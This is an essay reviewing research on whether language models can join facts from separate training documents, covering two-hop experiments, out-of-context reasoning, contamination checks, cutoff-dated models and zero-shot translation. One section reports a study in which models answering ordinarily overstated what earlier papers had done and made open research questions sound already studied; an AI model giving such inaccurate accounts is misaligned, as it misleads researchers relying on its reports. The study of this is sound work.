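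A network that answers immediately may not work in steps. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) describes it as unclear whether models break such a question into single lookups or learn the combined relation directly. A network that had learned "birthplace of the spouse" as one relation wouldn't need to identify Hay.

### Fictional couples

Real facts are poor material for testing this, because a model can answer correctly without joining them. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born could correctly guess the United States from her nationality, without knowing that she was born in 1984. It may also have read the answer to the whole question. Balesni and colleagues conclude from earlier research that memorized answers explain much, though not all, of models' success on real two-hop questions.

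They therefore invented 693 trios, each made up of two spouses and the city where the second was born. They trained four models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o) on the single facts, with each question and answer reworded in 30 ways. For 450 of the trios, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both with and without the intermediate step, so that the models could learn to answer such questions. They then tested the models on two-hop questions about the other 243 trios, whose two facts had appeared only in separate documents.

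All four models recalled the single facts and answered most of the test questions correctly with a chain of thought. Without one, they did no better than chance. For the two open models, Balesni and colleagues could also measure the probability of the correct city, which was about the same as that of a city picked at random from the other answers.

Balesni and colleagues then tried to help by training Llama's lower layers on the first facts and its higher layers on the second. This guarantees that the facts are stored in the order the model needs them, but it still failed to combine them. They also added a training signal that pushed a middle layer to represent the intermediate entity. The model learned to do this for the couples it had practised on, but not for new ones.

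Two other changes did help. Llama could answer some questions immediately if both facts about a trio had always appeared in the same training document. It could also do so without training on the facts, if the prompt contained them alongside the facts about ten other trios. Balesni and colleagues suggest that in the same-document case, the network may simply learn that "Russ" predicts "Showing", because the two names occur together.

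These failures count against Cunningham's claim. If one person wrote a document that contains both facts, that person presumably knew both, so the question isn't a pooled one. The exceptions are documents with several authors, such as a forum thread in which one villager mentions the well and another replies with the date of the bridge. Otherwise, pooled questions depend on facts from separate documents, which these models failed to join.

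The models did better when they had learned one of the facts before the experiment. Balesni and colleagues made up 17 sets of facts linking fictional people to real things, for example that a person's favourite programming language is Scala. After training on these facts, Llama recalled more than 99% of them and answered about 65% of direct questions about the real things, such as who created Scala. Without a chain of thought, it answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions, such as who created that person's favourite language. This is a little under a third of what it could have answered by always joining the facts correctly. The researchers invented the people for the experiment, so no document could have contained these answers and the network must have joined the facts itself.

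### Facts that have been used before

Balesni and colleagues were surprised that one familiar fact made such a difference, but didn't explain why it did. Work on much smaller networks suggests a reason. According to their review, a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues found that small transformers can learn to chain facts if they are trained for long enough, but not to chain facts in examples unlike those in training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, used the same kind of artificial data to find out why.

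The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on facts made of arbitrary symbols. Each fact appeared individually in the training data. Some facts, called *practised* here, also appeared in two-hop examples, which combine two facts. The rest were only *stated*. The test questions used pairs of facts that had not been combined in training.

| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new pairs |
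|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect, but long after the network had memorized its examples |
| Only stated | Practised | Improved later still, and only partly |
| Practised | Only stated | Stayed near chance |
| Only stated | Only stated | Stayed near chance |

Whether the second fact has been practised therefore matters most. To see why, Zhang and colleagues looked inside the network and found the intermediate entity at layer 5. They replaced its internal state there with the state from a different fact about the same entity. Early in training, this swap ruined the answer. Later it didn't, and the change coincided with the improvement on new pairs. The network had come to represent an entity the same way whichever fact it appeared in.

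The remaining failures came from the layers above. When the network learns the single fact "Hay was born in Showing", its lower layers retrieve the city and its upper layers only pass it on to the output. In a two-hop question, Hay isn't available until layer 5, so the upper layers have to retrieve the city, and training on single facts didn't train them to do this.

Zhang and colleagues tested two remedies. One was to continue training the upper layers on the single facts, with internal states as input instead of words. This substantially improved the two failing combinations. The other was a looped network, which runs the same four layers twice, so the second lookup uses the layers that learned the single facts. It did well on all four combinations. A chain of thought has a similar effect because it sends the intermediate entity through the lower layers again.

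This pattern fits the results with real models. People have written about the creator of Scala in many connections, so Llama had probably been trained on text that used that fact, whereas it had only seen Hay's birthplace stated. Balesni and colleagues conclude that a model can join two facts as long as one comes from its original training. That goes further than their test, because the new fact always came first in the chain in their experiment with real things.

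If the same holds for models trained on ordinary text, they should connect one person's obscure remark to something widely discussed more easily than they connect two obscure remarks. A model could more easily date the villagers' well if other people had also used the opening of the bridge to date things. This might help explain why Abreu and colleagues' network did as well as it did, since its 80,000 two-hop examples gave it practice with many of its facts.

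### Facts a model can state but not use

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tests the second possible problem, the form in which a network stores the intermediate entity. Each case changes a fact that the model has already learned. For example, Shi trains the model on the new fact that a person is a citizen of Japan, then asks it who the head of state of that person's country is. This is close to one criterion for an inference, that the answer should change in the right way when a premise changes.

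After ordinary training on the changed fact, Qwen2.5-7B answered 30% of 213 such questions correctly, compared with 54% when the original facts held. Some of the earlier correct answers could have come from recalling well-known combinations, which doesn't help once a premise has changed. But Shi also found that the network was often still using the old country. At the layer where the second lookup finishes, the internal state for "the country of citizenship of this person" was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of cases, even though the model could state the new one.

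Shi then replaced that internal state with the one the original network forms when it reads the new country's name in a neutral sentence. This alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a sentence-completion version of the test to about 54%, from between 21% and 28% depending on the training method. Using the state for the old country or an unrelated one didn't have this effect. The network could already perform the second lookup, but the first fact wasn't in a form that the lookup could use.

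Shi's remedy is to add a term to the training objective that penalizes the difference between the two states:

‖*h* − *e*‖² / ‖*e*‖².

Here *h* is the network's state at a chosen layer after it reads the description ("the country of citizenship of" the person), and *e* is the original network's state at the same layer after it reads "This is about Japan". A second term keeps the network's states for other people's countries unchanged. With both terms, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of the 213 questions correctly, more than it had with its original knowledge. On Balesni and colleagues' test with fictional people and real things, Llama 3 8B's score rose from 17% to 49%. It could be expected to reach at most 67%, its score when the question named the real thing.

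These results show that a standard transformer can join facts without writing anything down much more often than earlier experiments suggested. They don't show that imitation training teaches it to, because the extra terms don't come from predicting text and the experimenter has to specify which description refers to which entity. The entity must also be one the model has already learned about, so the method hasn't been shown to work for two new facts like those about Russ and Hay.

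Questions in which the changed fact comes last look much easier, and models given only plain training already score between 81% and 89% on them. But the correct answer is the word the model was just trained to give, so it may be giving that word without following the chain. On the harder questions, models trained by two existing methods made a similar mistake in between 25% and 56% of their errors, such as answering "Japan" when asked for a head of state.

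### Current models and written steps

Models have improved a good deal at answering without a chain of thought since these experiments began. *Think Fast* (2026) measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time when it answers immediately, where length is the time a person needs for the task. For the best models, that length is now just over three minutes, and it has doubled roughly every year for six years. If the trend continues, it will reach about seven minutes by 2028.

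The three-minute figure combines many kinds of task, so it may not apply to two-hop questions, even though anyone who knew both facts could answer one in far less time. A long calculation on numbers in the prompt is a different problem from finding two facts in the weights. One of the tasks is a lookup with several hops, and models did better on it when the prompt repeated the question. Adding meaningless filler instead made almost no difference. Repetition may help because a transformer reads from left to right, so by the time it processes the start of the repeated question, it can use information from the end of the first copy.

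Smaller models still struggle to join facts even when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which the prompt gives three people's birth years and then introduces three more people, stating only whose birth year each of them shares. The model has to give the birth year of one of these three. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. None of the networks tested, with 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens of training text, reliably did better, and changing the wording or the network's design didn't help. Llama 3 8B is about the same size and answered some questions correctly when the facts were in its prompt, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model can do this.

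The evidence that models can join facts from separate documents is therefore much stronger when the model writes out its steps. This still supports Cunningham's claim, because Balesni and colleagues' models learned to write the steps by imitating examples, without reinforcement learning or a program that checked their answers. They then answered questions about couples using facts they had seen only in separate documents. If different people had written those documents, these would have been pooled questions.

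The experiments with fictional couples are limited because their two-hop questions indicate which facts to look for. "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" mentions the marriage and the birthplace, so the model only has to identify the spouse and then recall where they were born. Someone who asks how old the well is may not know that the bridge is relevant. The model then has to find the connection without a hint from the question, and these experiments don't test whether it can.

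### Evidence scattered over thousands of documents

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested whether models can reach conclusions that depend on far more than two facts. They call this ability *inductive out-of-context reasoning*. It is inductive because the model has to generalize from many observations, and out of context because those observations are in its training data, not in the prompt.

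In the best-known of their five tasks, GPT-3.5 learned the distances and directions between "City 50337" and cities at least 2,000 km away. No document identified City 50337. One distance places it on a circle around a known city. A second distance normally narrows this to two points, and a third picks out one of them. If three people each knew one distance, the city's identity would be a pooled question much like the price of the new house.

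The fine-tuned models named the right city 56% of the time. Random guessing among the five hidden cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) would have been right 20% of the time. The models could also use what they had worked out. When asked about the local food, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the wrong options, they gave the right dish an average probability of 57%.

| Task | Content of each training document | What the model had to work out | GPT-3.5's result |
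|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | A distance or direction to a known city | Which city it is | Right 56% of the time |
| Functions | An input and output of a named function | The function's definition | Right for most simple functions, poor for more complex ones |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s is odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% average probability on the right value |
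| Coins | Results of flipping a named coin | How biased the coin is | Low accuracy, but some sensitivity to the bias |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions were used | Poor, but better than the baseline |

The coin task shows how much evidence a model can combine. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. The models were bad at stating the bias, but those trained on the 80% coin gave "80%" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin did. Treutlein and colleagues could identify the coin from these probabilities alone for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.

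The models seem to have joined the facts during training. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the documents in the prompt, GPT-3.5 essentially failed on locations, coins and parity without a chain of thought. The trained models therefore probably did not recall individual documents and work out the answer when asked.

This is limited evidence about ordinary training. Each hidden city had about 5,000 documents, all using the same label for it, whereas a real pooled question might depend on three passing remarks about a place that each writer describes differently. The models did much worse on the mixture task, which had no labels, and Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable. The models are also old, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both.

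In the online discussion of the paper, a commenter objects to calling this reasoning. The commenter argues that GPT-3.5 already had an internal representation of Paris, or of a function such as *x* − 176, and could already answer questions about it. In this view, training on thousands of examples only strengthened the connection between the new name and that representation until the name alone activated it.

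This may well describe what happens, but it doesn't make the result trivial. Only the distances taken together can determine that "City 50337" becomes connected to Paris and not to Brussels. If training adjusts the connection until it fits them all, it has in effect made an inference, just as a learner does when it fits weights to house prices. The objection is more convincing as a limit on how new the conclusions can be. The model picked out a city it already knew, and the experiment didn't require it to form a concept that nobody had.

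One of the researchers replies that models were much more reliable at predicting new examples than at saying what the examples were based on, so learning one skill doesn't automatically bring the other. A follow-up analysis in the same discussion found a correlation of only about 0.16 between how well a model predicted a function's outputs outside the training range and how well it could define the function. A model might therefore continue a record correctly but give the wrong answer when asked what the record means.

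### Recognizing a description from examples

Inference can also go from observations to the explanation that best fits them, which is called abduction. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three fictional chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of the chatbots' replies. The researchers then put examples of one chatbot's replies in the prompt, as if the model had written them, and asked the model its name.

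GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time before seeing any replies and at least 84% of the time after one or more replies in German, so the German replies account for only part of the 84%. It couldn't reliably identify the other two chatbots, and replies full of words beginning with vowels made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini failed to identify any of the three.

A second experiment gave somewhat better evidence. Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in seven stages on replies in which a growing share of words began with vowels. A model that had first read the chatbots' descriptions reached an average share of 50% after four stages, while one that had not read them took all seven. The first model also became more likely to call itself Axolotl, but that likelihood peaked at the second stage and had fallen below its starting level by the sixth. Imran and colleagues suggest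 the model may have been forgetting the descriptions as training went on.

They propose two explanations for the successes. The model may first recognize the behaviour and then recall whose it is, which would be a two-hop inference. Or the name and the behaviour may have become associated, so that German text makes the model more likely to produce "Pangolin". They suggest questions that could distinguish the two, such as which chatbot would *not* have written the replies, or whether the model is named after an amphibian. Association alone shouldn't be enough to answer either question, but they don't report asking them.

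### Is joining facts interpolation?

Estimating the distance from City 50337 to a city left out of the training data is interpolation in Cunningham's broad sense, because the model was trained on the answers to many similar questions. Naming City 50337 also requires the model to connect the pattern in the distances with geography it had already learned, because none of the training questions were about a city's name.

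The word "interpolation" fits two-hop questions even less well. Facts about fictional couples are atomic in the sense of Cunningham's 2025 note, because knowing where Hay was born doesn't help predict where anyone else was born. A model therefore can't estimate the birthplace of Russ's spouse from neighbouring answers. But the two records together determine the birthplace, because both mention Hay. Finding it takes a rule for following the shared name from one record to the other.

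A model might interpolate the rule. It has seen how to answer such questions about 450 trios, and it applies the same steps to the others. Its success with written steps is therefore good evidence that imitation can produce answers to pooled questions, but the method is closer to deduction than to the averaging and adding in Cunningham's linear example.

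## How can one tell whether an answer was worked out or recalled?

The researchers who invented City 50337 and the couple Russ and Hay knew that no document stated the answers to their test questions. Nobody knows whether this is true of an ordinary model's training data, because no person has read all of its trillions of words. Contamination, the presence of a test's questions or answers in that data, can make recall look like inference.

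A single document that states the answer is enough to show that a model could have recalled it. Failing to find such a document is much weaker evidence that the model worked the answer out, because the search result depends on where people looked and what they looked for.

### Searching for the same words

The simplest method is to check which sequences of *n* words, called *n*-grams, occur in both a model's output and its training text. In *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2023) built a set of such tests called RAVEN. They argued that a model's text is evidence of an ability only if it is good and new, because the credit for copied text belongs to whoever wrote the original.

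One study examined three networks trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia, and GPT-2, whose training text had 7.7 billion words. Each model continued 1,000 passages, and its continuations were compared with what people had actually written next. With the usual method of picking words, 2% to 3% of the Wikipedia models' two-word sequences were absent from the training text, against 6% of the human ones. Among sequences of more than six words, the models produced a larger share of new ones than people did. GPT-2 sometimes copied passages of over 1,000 words. Models therefore copy little on average, but the average doesn't show whether a particular answer was copied.

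This method misses paraphrases. Suppose a local newspaper once printed "Villagers sank the well in 1911". A model that answers "The well dates from 1911" may be recalling the newspaper, but the two sentences share no three-word sequence.

### Searching for the same meaning

Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, compare meanings instead. A separate network turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. The novelty of an output *y* is its distance from the closest document *d* in the training corpus *C*:

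min over *d* in *C* of [1 − cos(φ(*y*), φ(*d*))].

Here φ is the embedding, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

The method first uses a fast search to retrieve the 100 closest passages for each output. A slower program then compares pieces of the output, from 50 to 500 tokens long, with those passages. Finally, Davydov and colleagues divide the similarity score by the median score of human writing that isn't in the corpus, because even unseen human writing resembles something in a corpus this large. A result above 1 means that the output is closer to the training text than unseen human writing typically is.

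When applied to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training text, the method showed that the models reused training material over much longer stretches than word matching had suggested. Correct answers from versions trained to follow instructions were less similar to the training text than correct answers from the original models.

Such scores need careful interpretation. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, a SmolLM2 model answered that it isn't harmful, which scored 4.88. The version trained to follow instructions warned of a blockage in the digestive system and scored 0.51, which made its answer far more novel, since lower scores mean more novelty. The test counted both answers as correct, but its reference answer is that the gum passes through, so the more novel answer is also the more doubtful one. Davydov and colleagues acknowledge that nonsense counts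 as novel, so they kept only answers marked correct in this part of the study. They intend the scores for comparing sets of outputs, not for judging a single one.

The measure is also less reliable for answers pooled from several documents, because it compares an output with one document at a time. "The well dates from 1911" is close in meaning to the diary entry "The well dates from the year the bridge opened", so it would probably look like reuse, even though the diary doesn't give the year. We can't tell from a high similarity whether the document contains the answer or only one of its premises.

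### Several checks at once

When a developer keeps the training text secret, outsiders can't search it for an answer, so they can only try to set tasks where recall is implausible. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, used invented languages. They described the rules of each language to a model, without examples, and asked it to write or translate. In the hardest task, digits replace words and grammatical markers. "Her mother's cat" becomes 354075608, where 354 is "her", 756 is "mother's", 8 is "cat" and each 0 is a space. Some models translated the whole test passage without a mistake.

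Zimmerman and colleagues used six checks for earlier exposure. They tried similar tasks on many models and found that the tasks weren't trivial. They searched Google for text from three of the rules. They also searched eight large training corpora for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. Only one string appeared, in unrelated contexts and at most four times in any corpus.

The next two checks used the same corpora. The first tested whether simple word statistics could produce the answer, by finding the token that most often follows the end of each prompt. Of 12 versions of the two translation prompts, only one led to any part of the correct answer, and that part was in the wrong place. The second measured how much of a correct answer occurs anywhere in a corpus. For the answer "Mary gjyqazkjx pxmqiMary. PxmqiMary qtojx.", the longest match in one corpus was the last five characters.

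The sixth check measures how many tokens an answer has for its length, and it doesn't need a corpus. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before a model processes it. Tokenizers keep common strings whole and break rare ones into short pieces, so an answer with many tokens for its length is unlike ordinary training text. The token counts from thirteen tokenizers largely matched on which of the invented languages were the most unusual.

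Combining the checks is better than relying on any one of them, because a Google search might find a paraphrase that a string search misses. But the eight corpora are not the training data of GPT-4o or Qwen, two of the models tested. Zimmerman and colleagues admit that they can't guarantee the models had never been exposed to the rules. During their pilot tests, ChatGPT seemed to recall fragments of one rule weeks later.

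Even if we can rule out recall, these tasks are only indirect evidence for Cunningham's claim. The prompt contains all the rules of the language, so a person who read it could work out the translation too. Success shows that a model can apply unfamiliar instructions, but it doesn't show that the model can combine what different people know.

### Tracing an answer to its documents

A document may resemble an answer without having contributed to it. Attribution methods therefore ask a causal question: how would the answer have changed if the model had never trained on this document? The direct way to find out is to remove the document and train the model again, which is far too expensive to repeat for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model:

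influence of document *x* on the answer = −∇*f*(θ)′ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*, θ).

θ stands for the model's internal numbers, *f* for the log-probability it gives the answer, and *L* for its prediction error on the document. Training on *x* pushes θ in the direction −∇*L*, which reduces that error. ∇*f* is the direction that would make the answer more probable. The influence is positive if the two directions broadly agree, after *H*⁻¹ has corrected for how strongly the rest of the training data resists each change. *H* is far too large to compute for a real model, so researchers approximate it.

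In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used this method on two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each model's answers to 80 questions. Half the questions were about facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain. The others needed a short calculation, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points. The researchers then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question.

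| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Calculations with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The documents that most influenced the calculations often showed how to do them. For every slope question, the 100 documents that most influenced the larger model included at least one that gave the method as code or a formula. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, whereas different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures and were applying them to new numbers.

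This is good evidence against simple recall, but it comes from a sample of 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of such models' training data. The calculations might depend on rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the sample contained answers to steps in 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and the documents containing them did not rank among the most influential. The study also left out the later training on instructions, which might have contributed.

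They treated the answer to (7 − 4) × 7 as present if one document contained 7 − 4 = 3 and another contained 3 × 7 = 21. Both cases they found for calculations were of this kind. In a test of Cunningham's claim with pooled questions, such a result would count in favour of inference. If the two villagers' diaries were among the most influential documents for "The well dates from 1911", and no document giving the date was, the model would appear to have combined the diaries.

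A sample is very unlikely to reveal this pattern, though. If it contains 1% of the training documents and each diary occurs once, the chance that it includes both is 1 in 10,000. Attribution over the full training text would be much better, but for a single question it takes about as much computation as training the model. In their review of later work, Davydov and colleagues know of only one study, by Chang and colleagues in 2025, that computed attribution scores for an entire pretraining corpus. They contrast it with OLMoTrace, a 2025 tool that searches trillions of tokens quickly but only for matching words, so it doesn't show whether the text it finds influenced the answer.

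### Models whose reading stops at a date

A model can't recall something nobody had written before its training cutoff. Some developers therefore train models from scratch only on text from before a chosen date, so that researchers can test them on later discoveries. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) calls these "vintage" language models. An extreme example would be a model trained only on texts up to 1601 that must predict Brahe's journal.

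*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents such models for Polish from before 1918, reviews several earlier families. Some have recent cutoffs, such as ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Its developers wanted to test forecasts without the risk that the model had already read about the outcome. Others stop much earlier:

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Score on ARC-Easy |
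|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 | 1.22 billion | London, 1800–1875 | 30.3% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | Britain, 1837–1899 | 33.9% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | Up to 1900 | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, 1700–1913 | 43.3% |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens, cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 | Not tested |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens, up to 1930 | 55.8% |

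Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), who built TypewriterLM, report the scores in *A Language Model from 1913*. *Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026) gives the amount of text Talkie was trained on. ARC-Easy is a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, unrelated to Chollet's puzzles. Guessing would score about 25%, and Qwen3-4B, a modern model with 4 billion parameters, scored 77.4%. The historical models are so weak that we could learn little about imitation in general from their failure to make a later discovery.

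A cutoff is also hard to enforce. Old books reach a model through modern libraries, which add stamps, catalogue entries and notes. Luo and colleagues report that an early model trained on London texts still wrote "Digitized by Google", and that Talkie correctly named the American president of 1936. Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930, so Talkie could have guessed, but a leak is much more likely. Luo and colleagues used automatic rules to remove such additions for TypewriterLM, but concede that removing everything remains difficult.

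Later training can introduce modern knowledge, because developers often use current models to write or grade the examples. In TypewriterLM's examples, the answers contain only words from a passage written before 1913, plus common words such as "the". But Luo and colleagues had Claude Opus, a modern model, write the questions for the first 1,000 answers, and then had people check them for modern knowledge. A test of inference could avoid this risk by using the version trained only on historical text.

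To find out whether the cutoff holds, Luo and colleagues collected descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and measured how improbable each model found them. The measure, bits per byte, is

−ln *P*(description) / (ln 2 × length in bytes),

where *P* is the probability that the model gives the text. A higher value means that the text was less expected. The historical models found events after their cutoffs less expected than earlier ones, while Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, gave fairly even values throughout. For Talkie, the measure rose after 1930, most clearly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off, according to its developers in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*.

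These results suggest that the cutoffs broadly work, but an average can't rule out a leak about one discovery. Part of the rise may also come from unfamiliar words, since a model from 1913 would assign "television" a low probability whatever the sentence was about.

Luo and colleagues also ask each model when an event took place, and treat a correct answer about an event after the cutoff as a leak. That is reasonable for a war or an election, whose date nobody could have worked out in 1913. But a test of inference would have to count a correct answer from after the cutoff as evidence of inference. If a 1913 model gave a result first published in 1925, it might have worked the result out, or its training data might have included a stray modern footnote, and the answer alone wouldn't show which.

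The evaluation of TypewriterLM covers general language ability and the cutoff, but not later discoveries, and the model's surprise at later events doesn't show whether it can infer such discoveries. A fair test would have to use pooled questions, not ones that needed a new observation, such as Alexander Fleming's in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. The wording of a question could still give the answer away, because a question writer who already knows the answer also knows which facts to mention.

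Even a perfect cutoff doesn't completely rule out recall, because a discovery may have been written down before it became widely known. If an obscure journal printed the result in 1890 and everyone forgot it, the result could still be in the training data of a model with a 1913 cutoff.

### Has someone already answered it?

For most current models, researchers have neither a convenient training cutoff nor access to the training text, so they search the published literature for earlier work that contains the question or result. They increasingly leave this search to language models, which can miss earlier work or report a match where there is none.

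Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, took 40 research questions from papers newly accepted by a conference on language models. The papers had appeared after the tested models' training ended, and Zyskind excluded them from the models' searches. He asked each model about a question in the ordinary way and then, separately, for a plain yes or no on whether anyone had studied it. The difference between the two is the reporting gap:

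gap = 100 × (share of "no" judgments − share of ordinary answers that plainly call the question open).

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers, a gap of 90 percentage points. The gap for the other five systems was at least 30 points. The ordinary answers rarely claimed that someone had already done the work. They typically acknowledged that the question was open but described most of the work as already done in related papers.

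All 40 questions were open, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 100%. Zyskind therefore also tested the models on a mix of studied and open questions, and they judged 89% to 99% correctly, with both groups weighted equally. When a question had been studied and the relevant paper was available, 88% to 100% of the models' ordinary answers also stated plainly that it had been studied. The models could therefore distinguish the two kinds of question, and their ordinary answers were unclear mainly on open ones.

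Much of the problem was that the models overstated what earlier papers had done. For the 40 new questions, the models' answers included 43 claims that a paper nearly or fully answered the question, and 34 were wrong. When the same models checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of those 34. Building the answer from the separate judgment and checks raised Astra's share of plain statements from 8% to 95%.

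Zyskind cites an earlier study in which a model dismissed a new combination of ideas after finding the components in separate papers. This error is especially likely with pooled answers, because every premise is already in print. A search should therefore look for a statement of the conclusion rather than its premises.

The opposite error is to miss an earlier result and so treat a recalled answer as a discovery. The earlier paper may use different terms, be in another language or exist only as a scan that no search engine has indexed. Ruis and colleagues found that the influential documents for English factual questions often gave the answers in languages such as Spanish or Portuguese, so a model may well draw on a source that an English search would miss. Even Zyskind's labels could contain this error, because he relied on peer reviewers to recognize what was new, and they can overlook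 papers too.

This second error, mistaking an old answer for a new one, is more serious when testing whether models infer. Suppose a model produces 1,000 correct answers that look new, but only 10 are. If a search finds earlier statements of 95% of the other 990, it misses about 50. About 60 answers then pass as new, and five out of six of them are old. Critics of discoveries credited to models often suspect this error.

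### The same model with and without its evidence

One can also test directly whether the answer depends on its premises. The easiest way is to give a model some data in one run and withhold them in another.

In *Agent-Driven Corpus Linguistics* (2026), Yu, Yu and colleagues connected a language model to a searchable collection of 69 English texts, about 5 million tokens, and told it to investigate intensifiers, words such as "very" that strengthen an adjective. The model proposed hypotheses, searched the collection and revised its ideas. Among other things, it described and measured a historical shift from "so" to "very" to "really". For comparison, the researchers then gave the same model the task without access to the texts.

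They conclude that the texts let the model replace vague trends with exact figures, revise a hypothesis when the data contradicted it, and organize its findings to fit what it had seen. Four of its five hypotheses came from what it already knew. The fifth, that the use of intensifiers depends on the type of text, came from an unexpected pattern in the data. Without the comparison, a reader could easily have assumed that all five came from the search.

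The software also logs every search with its result, so anyone can check whether a figure came from the texts, which no search of training data can show. But a logged figure only proves that the model counted something, and the model may still have recalled its interpretation. The same system reproduced two published studies on a larger collection of texts. This is a good test of its counting but not of discovery, since the model might already have read the studies.

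If the model gets the answer only with the data, the data mattered, but the comparison is less informative if it also gets the answer without them, because it may have known the answer already or remembered the same premises. Zyskind encountered this problem when he replaced the closest paper in a model's reading list with a less relevant one. Models that named the missing paper from memory still hedged in 81% of their answers, compared with 17% of the others. Because a model can remember a document that has been removed from the prompt, a strict version of the test has to keep the premise out of the training text too.

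## Does a model answer questions that no one person can?

A language model can outscore every individual person on a broad exam without answering any question that no person can. People who think models already know more than anyone usually point to this breadth. Suppose an exam is half law and half chemistry. A lawyer gets 90% of the law questions right and 30% of the chemistry questions, a chemist does the reverse, and a model gets 85% of both. The model scores 85% overall and each specialist 60%, so the model easily meets the strong standard, which compares it with the best single person. But someone who sent each question to the right specialist would score 90%, and in this example the lawyer or the chemist could also answer each question the model gets right.

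Cunningham gives the similar example of a program that learns to recognize tumours from one radiologist's labels on children's scans and another's on animals' scans. It could outperform either radiologist overall, and he rightly counts this as specialization.

We would learn more from exams if some questions required knowledge of both subjects. For example, deciding whether a seller is liable for a seal that a solvent slowly dissolves takes a chemist's knowledge of the solvent and a lawyer's knowledge of the rule on hidden defects. Ordinary exams leave out such questions because examiners want questions that good candidates can answer.

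### Translation without a common speaker

Cunningham's best candidate is translation between two languages when no one person speaks both, though he cited no test of it. A hundred languages form 4,950 pairs, and some may have no common speaker. Suppose nobody speaks both Faroese and Tongan, but one person speaks Faroese and English and another speaks English and Tongan. Translating from Faroese into Tongan is then a pooled question.

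A translation model turns a sentence into an internal state and writes the translation from that state. If it used separate parameters for each pair of languages, learning to translate Faroese into English wouldn't help it write Tongan. *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a model that uses all its parameters for every language. Such a model can have less to learn if it gives sentences with the same meaning similar states, whatever their language. If a Faroese sentence and its English translation lead to nearly the same state, and the model can write Tongan from the English one, it can also write Tongan from the Faroese one. Answering a two-hop question, which chains two facts, depends on a similar match between states.

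Google's researchers found that their model could do what they call zero-shot translation, which is translating directly between two languages when the training data contains no paired sentences for them. Visualizations of the network also suggested that it had learned a partly shared representation of all the languages. The translations evidently left room for improvement, because the researchers then added paired sentences for the new pair and found that a small number gave satisfactory results. This is harder to do when nobody speaks both languages, since nobody can write the paired sentences without help.

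Translation is "zero-shot" when the training data has no paired text for the two languages. Researchers can withhold that text even when millions of people speak both languages. Zero-shot results are still relevant evidence, because the model faces the same task whether or not bilingual people exist. The main difference is that languages without a common speaker are likely to be small, with little text, so the model may have learned each of them badly.

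Nobody can compare a Faroese original with its Tongan translation, but researchers can still check the translation. An author could write a new text in English, which one translator puts into Faroese and another, working independently, puts into Tongan. The model then translates the Faroese version into Tongan, and a Tongan speaker compares the result with the human translation. The text has to be new because a model might recall the matching passage of a widely translated text such as the Bible.

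Another check avoids the third language. A Faroese speaker writes instructions for arranging some coloured blocks, a Tongan speaker follows the model's Tongan translation, and the two compare photographs of the results. Translating the text back into Faroese is a much weaker check, because a model that left every sentence in Faroese both times would pass.

A chain of two translators, with English in the middle, could often do as well as the model. If each translator preserves the meaning of 95% of sentences and their errors are independent, the chain preserves about 90%. The chain also loses distinctions that English doesn't make. French *tu* and German *du* are both familiar forms of "you", but the second translator, who sees only "you", can't tell whether to write *du* or the formal *Sie*. The first translator could fix this by adding a note.

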